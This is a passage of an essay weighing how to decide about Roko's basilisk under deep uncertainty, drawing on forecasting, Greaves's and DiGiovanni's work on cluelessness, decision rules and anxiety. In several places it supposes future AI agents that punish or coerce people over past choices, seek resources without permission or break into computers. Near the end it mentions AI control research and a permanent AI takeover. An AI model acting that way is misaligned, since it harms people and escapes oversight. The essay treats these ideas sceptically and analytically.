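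*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, looked at forecasts that people had made for 2025. Three quarters of the forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI as capable as humans would have extremely bad results, such as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is some evidence against the suspicion that worried people exaggerate how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't test whether their fear of extinction is justified.

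Opponents can also work together to find out why they disagree. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of an exchange among 22 people. Those concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. Neither group moved much, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Koçak and colleagues note that such efforts take months and produce little agreement. But the participants did learn that evidence from the next few years was unlikely to settle their dispute.

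By 2026 the institute had reported that, judging by recent test results, the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress in AI. Sceptics in the wider debate who rely on slow progress should therefore be less confident. Those who expect fast progress but doubt that AI will want to harm anyone can keep their view, because the results concern AI's abilities, not its motives.

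### What still works for punishment arguments

Most of these methods work only after something has happened, but arguments about how a superintelligence would treat its predecessors predict almost nothing that people could observe before it exists.

| Method | Extinction by AI | Punishment or reward for the past |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered premises with credences | Usable | Usable, but most credences have little evidence behind them |
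| Precursor predictions | Some, such as agents that seek resources without permission | Almost none, except perhaps agents that harm past opponents with nothing to gain |
| Evidence named in advance | Usable for progress and present behaviour | Usable for premise 1 and in part for premises 2 and 4 |
| Bets | Possible if the sceptic pays first | Hardly possible, since no date would ever prove the believer wrong |
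| Scored forecasts | Usable for progress and incidents | Usable for premise 1 only |
| Structured exchanges | Can locate the disagreement | Can locate it, but events may never resolve it |

People can also check, without any observations, whether someone's beliefs are consistent, whether her conclusion still holds if a premise changes slightly, and whether the same reasoning would justify the opposite demand.

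Suppose a man asks his friends to fund an AI laboratory because he thinks there is a 10% chance that a future AI will punish them if they don't. They ask him for his credence in each of the seven premises, assuming that those before it are true. He gives 90%, 40%, 50%, 50%, 30%, 60% and 70%. These multiply to about 1.1%, so he has to lower his 10% estimate or raise some of his credences and explain why. If he also says that a superintelligence's mind would be far beyond human understanding, he should explain how he knows that it wants a donation.

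He has assumed that the AI cares about people and regrets every death it could have prevented by arriving sooner. His friends then suppose that it still cares about people, but instead regrets every death that careless AI development caused. This is at least as plausible, and it reverses the AI's demand, because the AI would now want people to slow down. His argument gives them no reason to expect one version over the other.

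Finally, they try to use his own reasoning to support the opposite demand. He says they should donate because a kind AI would punish people for delay in order to save lives. They can reply that a kind AI would punish haste for the same reason, so they should refuse. If he can't find a step that works in his version and fails in theirs, he has given them no reason to donate. The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does better on this test. The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone gives no reason to build one sooner, so people who want to build one need other premises, such as that it would cure diseases or that a rival country would build it anyway. This doesn't show that the book's premises are true, only that they favour one course of action.

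The sceptic among his friends has to pass the same checks. She puts the chance of punishment below one in a billion. If she gives premise 1 a credence of 90%, her credences in the other six must average about 3%. She has good reasons for a low credence in premise 5, because hardly anyone can predict how a superintelligence would behave. But if its behaviour is that hard to predict, she can't be 97% sure that it won't care about the past, so her credence in premise 2 should be higher than 3%.

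Her objection to premise 4 is that an agent would gain nothing by punishing people for the past. This objection also fails under a small change in assumptions, if the agent wants to frighten others who can still oppose it. Her objection to premise 6, that nobody knows which act the agent wants, still holds in that case, so she should rely on it more.

Someone who refuses to donate to the laboratory needs an ordinary reason, such as having better uses for her money or thinking that the laboratory is dangerous. She can't argue that refusing is safe because nobody has seen an agent punish people for it. Nobody has seen one punish people for donating either, so the same reasoning would make donating safe.

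She would do better to drop the figure of one in a billion and claim only that her friend hasn't given her a reason to act. She can also tell him what would raise her credence in punishment, such as careful experiments in which capable agents gave up resources to harm people who could no longer affect them. Before donating, she would still want evidence about which act a future agent would punish. He should name a result that would lower his own credences, such as the same experiments finding no agents that did this. If no result could lower them, he can't count any result as support.

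## How can one decide when the probabilities cannot be fixed?

Someone whose friend asks her to fund an AI laboratory has to give the money or keep it, even if neither of them can tell whether Roko's agent is more likely than an opposed one. In the running example, where complying loses her 1 unit and the punishment loses her 1,000,000, she should comply only if *p*, the chance of punishment for refusing, exceeds *q*, the chance of punishment for complying, by more than one in a million. If she can't estimate the difference that precisely, she might hope that the two threats cancel out. Otherwise she needs a way to choose without precise probabilities.

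### When do unknown effects cancel out?

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses someone who helps an old lady across the road. He delays her, himself and the people they meet by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of them conceive. What those children do will matter far more than one safe crossing. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to balance out. Someone who steps forward each time a coin lands heads and back each time it lands tails will on average be about 8 steps from her starting point after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. So nobody can know whether helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

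Helping her is still sensible. It might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, and every such possible consequence of helping has an equally plausible counterpart for walking past. If he gives both equal credence, they don't affect which act has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

Greaves's answer depends on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal credence when the evidence favours none of them. Many philosophers reject this principle because it can give contradictory results. If we know nothing about the books on a shelf, the chance that the next one is red seems to be 1/2 when we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 when we divide them into ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks some narrower version must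 be right, because researchers assume something like it when they interpret medical trials. She treats the twin stories as a clear case where it applies.

Cluelessness is complex when there are reasons of different kinds on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, and the effects of that change could be larger than the direct benefit. Some argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so no plausible principle requires us to give them equal weight just because neither is conclusive.

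Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause suffering in another world, but not typing it might do the same, so this is a case of simple cluelessness. The basilisk mostly involves complex cluelessness, because an AI's wish to exist counts in favour of complying, while rival AIs and agents that punish people for giving in to extortion count against it. Some possibilities do nearly mirror each other, such as a kind AI that punishes delay and a kind AI that punishes haste, and indifference between those two is reasonable. But nobody has found a counterpart for every consideration, so a sceptic can't use the principle of indifference to show that *p* equals *q*.

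Greaves points out that people face complex cluelessness all the time, for example when they choose a job or decide whether to have children. Most accept that their choice will be partly arbitrary and make it anyway. She suspects either that people who agonise over charity are overreacting or that something else explains their discomfort. For someone who can't weigh the arguments about the basilisk, only the imagined punishment makes the situation unusual.

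### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The difficulty goes beyond the arguments people can list. Anthony DiGiovanni's essay *Cluelessness* (2026), which shares its title with Greaves's paper, is about unawareness. People haven't thought of some possibilities at all, and they know others only in outline. For instance, "a superintelligence that cares about the past" covers a huge variety of agents that would treat people differently.

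DiGiovanni's argument is about impartial altruism, which counts an action's effects on everyone, however distant. It has three premises. First, to prefer one action on these grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an ideal version of herself, who could account for every consequence, would give it the higher expected value. Second, she has no such reason if her picture of the consequences is too coarse. Third, everyone's picture of the consequences across the whole cosmos is too coarse. He concludes that impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other.

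In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) shows how a coarse possibility makes expected values imprecise. He splits the possibility into more specific versions and considers several ways of dividing the probability among them. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that some agent will punish people for how they responded to the idea of the basilisk, either those who refused or those who complied. If punishing refusers gets 80% of that probability and punishing compliers gets 20%, complying gains 59 units on average. With the shares reversed, complying loses 61. DiGiovanni thinks one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable division of the probability, so here neither complying nor refusing is better.

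He adds that the possibilities people have thought of are probably a biased sample, because people notice ideas that interest them and hear the ones their friends repeat. Someone who has read of ten agents that punish refusal and two that punish compliance has learned something about what people like to write, but very little about future AI.

DiGiovanni says a decision-maker can't assume that the possibilities she hasn't thought of cancel out, because each new one she discovers should change what she expects of the rest. A reader answered that this was good news, because if we can learn from discoveries which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries point in several directions and that not knowing how to combine them is different from having no information.

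Other critics argue that people's best guesses are at least slightly better than chance, as they are in forecasts of world politics, and that this is enough to act on. That argument is weak for the basilisk, because nobody has a record of successful guesses about superintelligences.

DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't apply directly to someone who fears for herself, because she isn't acting as an impartial altruist. He thinks people can trust their judgement in everyday matters, where they understand how things work and have often succeeded before. She has neither advantage when judging what a superintelligence will do to her. But even if she is clueless about future agents, she can still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion, which he thinks his argument doesn't undermine. For example, if she knows her sister needs help with the rent, compassion gives her a reason to help.

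### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose she can say only that *p* − *q* lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001. The expected gain from complying is 1,000,000 × (*p* − *q*) − 1, so it could be anything from −101 to 99 units. Greaves compares three rules for people with imprecise credences like hers.

A liberal rule permits any act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. It permits both complying and refusing, because each is better in part of the range. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better anywhere in the range, so it forbids both. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate which act is permitted. Greaves thinks this last rule best captures how uncomfortable such decisions feel, but none of the three settles whether the woman should comply.

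The liberal rule is the easiest to accept, although it has some odd results. The calculation already includes the cost of complying, so the woman cannot also use it as a tiebreaker. If the cost rose to 50 units, the expected gain from complying would run from −150 to 50, and the rule would still permit her to comply. It would forbid complying only if the cost exceeded 100. The rule is also sensitive to outliers. If she considered a thousand estimates of *p* − *q* and refusing was better on all but one, she could still do either.

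She could instead compare the midpoints of the ranges. The midpoint of −101 and 99 is −1, which favours refusing. But this result depends on her choosing a symmetrical range. If she raised the upper end from 0.0001 to 0.00011, the gain would run from −101 to 109, and the midpoint of 4 would favour complying. Someone who can't fix the probabilities probably can't fix the ends of the range that precisely either.

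### Preparing for the worst

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under maximin, a person chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad. An act's regret in a given situation is how much worse off it leaves her than the best act for that situation would have. Under minimax regret, she chooses the act whose greatest possible regret is smallest. The table shows the values and regrets in the running example.

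| Which agent will exist? | Value of complying | Value of refusing | Regret after complying | Regret after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Roko's agent | −1 | −1,000,000 | 0 | 999,999 |
| An opposed agent | −1,000,001 | 0 | 1,000,001 | 0 |

If she considers only the first two rows, complying is the better choice under both rules. If she complies, she can lose at most 1 unit, and her greatest possible regret is 1. If she refuses, those figures are 1,000,000 and 999,999.

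Adding the opposed agent reverses the advice. If she complies, the worst outcome is now a loss of 1,000,001, because she both pays and suffers the punishment. This is 1 unit worse than the worst outcome of refusing, so she should refuse under maximin. She should also refuse under minimax regret, since her maximum regret is 1,000,001 if she complies and 999,999 if she refuses. Neither result depends on how likely she thinks the opposed agent is, as long as it is on her list of possibilities.

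This isn't a good argument for refusing, because the result is fragile. If the opposed agent's punishment were just 10 units milder, either rule would again lead her to comply. The outcome depends on which agents she happens to imagine and exactly how severe she imagines their punishments to be. That makes these poor rules for someone who is unaware of many possibilities.

The two rules can also give different answers about promises. Suppose the only agent on her list would reward her with 1,000,000 units for complying. Under maximin she should refuse, because the worst result of complying is that she gives something up and gets nothing in return. She should comply under minimax regret, because she would lose far more by missing the reward than by complying for nothing.

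### Why precaution gives no direction

A believer may say that it is better to be safe than sorry. The precautionary principle is a more formal version of this idea. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

The principle works best when people know which act is the cautious one. A ship's captain who hears that there may be rocks ahead can slow down, which makes a collision less likely and seldom creates a comparable danger. The woman doesn't know which act is the cautious one. Donating protects her from Roko's agent but exposes her to an opposed one, and refusing does the reverse. The principle therefore supports donating if she applies it to the first threat and refusing if she applies it to the second.

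She might try to hedge by donating half as much. Greaves observes that some charitable donors do this when they are unsure whether their gifts do good. But both agents could then punish her, because Roko's AI would have punished people who gave less than all their disposable income, and an opposed agent might punish any donation.

Precaution does offer guidance on the more ordinary dangers of AI. If the laboratory might build something that harms people, that is a reason to be cautious about funding it, whether or not a superintelligence would ever punish anyone.

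### One chain or many considerations

Holden Karnofsky, whose adjustment for rough estimates would shrink the value of complying almost to nothing, has also described a less mathematical approach called cluster thinking. *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014) contrasts it with sequence thinking, in which a person builds a single model, makes her best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of each according to how reliable it is. One uncertain perspective can't outweigh all the others just because it involves an enormous number.

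The basilisk is a clear case of sequence thinking. It has seven premises, and the size of the punishment makes the conclusion seem urgent even if every step is doubtful. Someone using cluster thinking would treat the whole argument as one perspective among several. She would also ask what else her money could do, whether the laboratory is safe, how people who know the argument well have responded to it, and how often she has been glad that she gave in to a threat she couldn't check. The answers all seem to favour keeping the money or spending it on something else.

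Their agreement is most useful if they are independent. If her only reason for trusting the people who rejected the basilisk is that they share her doubts about decision theory, she has counted those doubts twice. Karnofsky also values sequence thinking as a way to find and discuss ideas. People might never notice an unusual danger if they dropped every argument that conflicted with their other views.

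DiGiovanni would object that a rule of thumb needs a reason too. Anyone who says that cluster thinking leads to better results should explain why it would in this case. Its successes in business or charity are only weak evidence about superintelligence. But they are better evidence than the basilisk's defenders have, since no one has ever confirmed that a decision based on a chain of reasoning like theirs succeeded.

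### Arguments one cannot evaluate

Scott Alexander defends a simpler kind of caution in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was younger, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric theory of ancient history and found it convincing. Then he read Velikovsky's critics and found them just as convincing, until he read Velikovsky's replies. He decided that he didn't know enough about the ancient world to tell good arguments from bad ones. If false arguments would convince him as easily as true ones, finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true.

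Someone with no training in decision theory may not see what is wrong with Roko's post. She can admit this and still decline to send money, as she probably would if a stranger showed her a clever scheme for doubling her savings.

Alexander usually defers to experts. That works well for ancient history, where historians can check claims against inscriptions and ruins. Experts on decision theory can check parts of the basilisk argument, but there are no experts on how superintelligences behave. He also thinks it is good that some people take strange arguments seriously, because otherwise nobody would discover the few that are right. His advice suits a reader deciding what to do with her savings better than a researcher with time to investigate.

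### Is common sense reliable here?

When an argument reaches a strange conclusion and nobody can evaluate it, people often fall back on common sense. The forum member who doubted the basilisk recommended this to the member who feared it, saying that emotions can distort people's reasoning and that common sense has kept most of humanity reasonably sane. The worried member replied that common sense is often mistaken, especially about things humans did not evolve to deal with, such as a superintelligence.

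Common sense tends to assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so it can miss rapid change. Suppose 100 people in a country have a new disease and the number of cases doubles every three days. In the first week, someone relying on common sense might see no reason to worry, because she doesn't know anyone who is ill. After a month there are more than 100,000 cases. Anyone who used common sense to rule out rapid changes in AI would be making the same mistake.

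But the person who worried about the disease could count the cases, see them double and work out what would happen if they kept doubling. She also knew that avoiding crowds would make her safer. These were good reasons to overrule common sense, and the argument for the basilisk has no similar support. Common sense can't show that a superintelligence will leave people alone. But a believer who asks someone to abandon common sense should offer a better guide, and he can't yet say which act is safer.

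### Should she wait?

Someone who keeps her money this year can still donate it next year, but a donation is hard to get back. When the probabilities are unclear, this is a reason to prefer the choice she can reverse.

Waiting is most valuable if she might learn something. Suppose she thinks *p* − *q* is equally likely to be 0.0001 or −0.0001, and she has a 1% chance of discovering which within a year. Donating now has an expected value of −1 unit. If she waits, there is a 0.5% chance that she will discover that donating is right, which would be worth 99 units. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.5 units, if a donation next year would count as much as one today.

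Roko's agent might not accept waiting, because it wants to exist as soon as possible. The most useful evidence, such as how a superintelligence treats people, will arrive only after it is too late to help build one, so for most people waiting will in practice mean refusing to help. Waiting does not guarantee safety, since an agent could punish delay as easily as anything else. DiGiovanni makes a similar objection to altruists who want to save their resources until the situation is clearer, because saving also has consequences that nobody can foresee.

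Someone waiting for evidence can name the findings that would make her reconsider, then stop thinking about the subject until somebody reports them.

### How anxiety makes a story seem likely

A frightening possibility is hard to stop thinking about, and thinking about it can make it seem more probable. The doubting forum member warned the worried one that his own brain was acting as Pascal's mugger. Anxiety had made an imagined future feel plausible, and because the stakes were terrible, the lack of evidence then seemed excusable.

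Details make a predicted punishment easier to picture, but they can't make it more probable. "A future AI will punish me" is true whenever "A future AI will find my old emails, rebuild my mind from them and punish the copy in a replica of my flat" is true. If the first statement has a 1% chance of being true and only a tenth of such cases would involve all those details, the second has a 0.1% chance.

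Going over the same story can also feel like gaining new evidence. Suppose a man starts with a credence of one in 1,000 and lies awake worrying for ten nights. If he treats each night's fear as an observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, his credence will rise to about 5.5%. He has learned nothing new, so his credence should still be one in 1,000.

One way to notice this is to write down a credence and the reasons for it while calm, and to change it only for a new reason. Another is to imagine the opposed agent in as much detail as Roko's. If the second story becomes frightening too, the fear probably came from the details. An anxious person may still be right, since people are often anxious about real dangers. Embarrassment can also distort judgement, by making someone dismiss an idea because it sounds ridiculous. A person who has worried for weeks may get more help from a friend or a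 doctor than from another argument.

### When waiting for evidence is dangerous

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that governments will neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before regulating AI. Defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The three researchers still want governments to use evidence, so they propose starting with rules that help people find it, such as requiring companies to report incidents and let independent experts assess their systems.

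This approach suits dangers that have early signs. AI agents that break into other companies' computers leave records that investigators can study. A rule requiring companies to report such break-ins is useful whether the danger is large or small. Waiting for proof could be harmful, because the systems may become more capable and more widespread in the meantime.

A believer in the basilisk can't use this argument to ask for a donation, because no company can report what an agent that doesn't exist would want, and donating to an AI laboratory wouldn't reveal it. At most, the argument supports paying for experiments on present AI systems, which sceptics could also support.

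DiGiovanni doubts that even safety measures are clearly good for the whole future. His example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if they have harmful goals. He supposes that this work might lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1 point, perhaps because it makes companies complacent. He says he made up these figures to show how little anyone knows. But a government can find out whether a security rule prevented break-ins last year, and change the rule if it didn't, without knowing how it affects the whole future.
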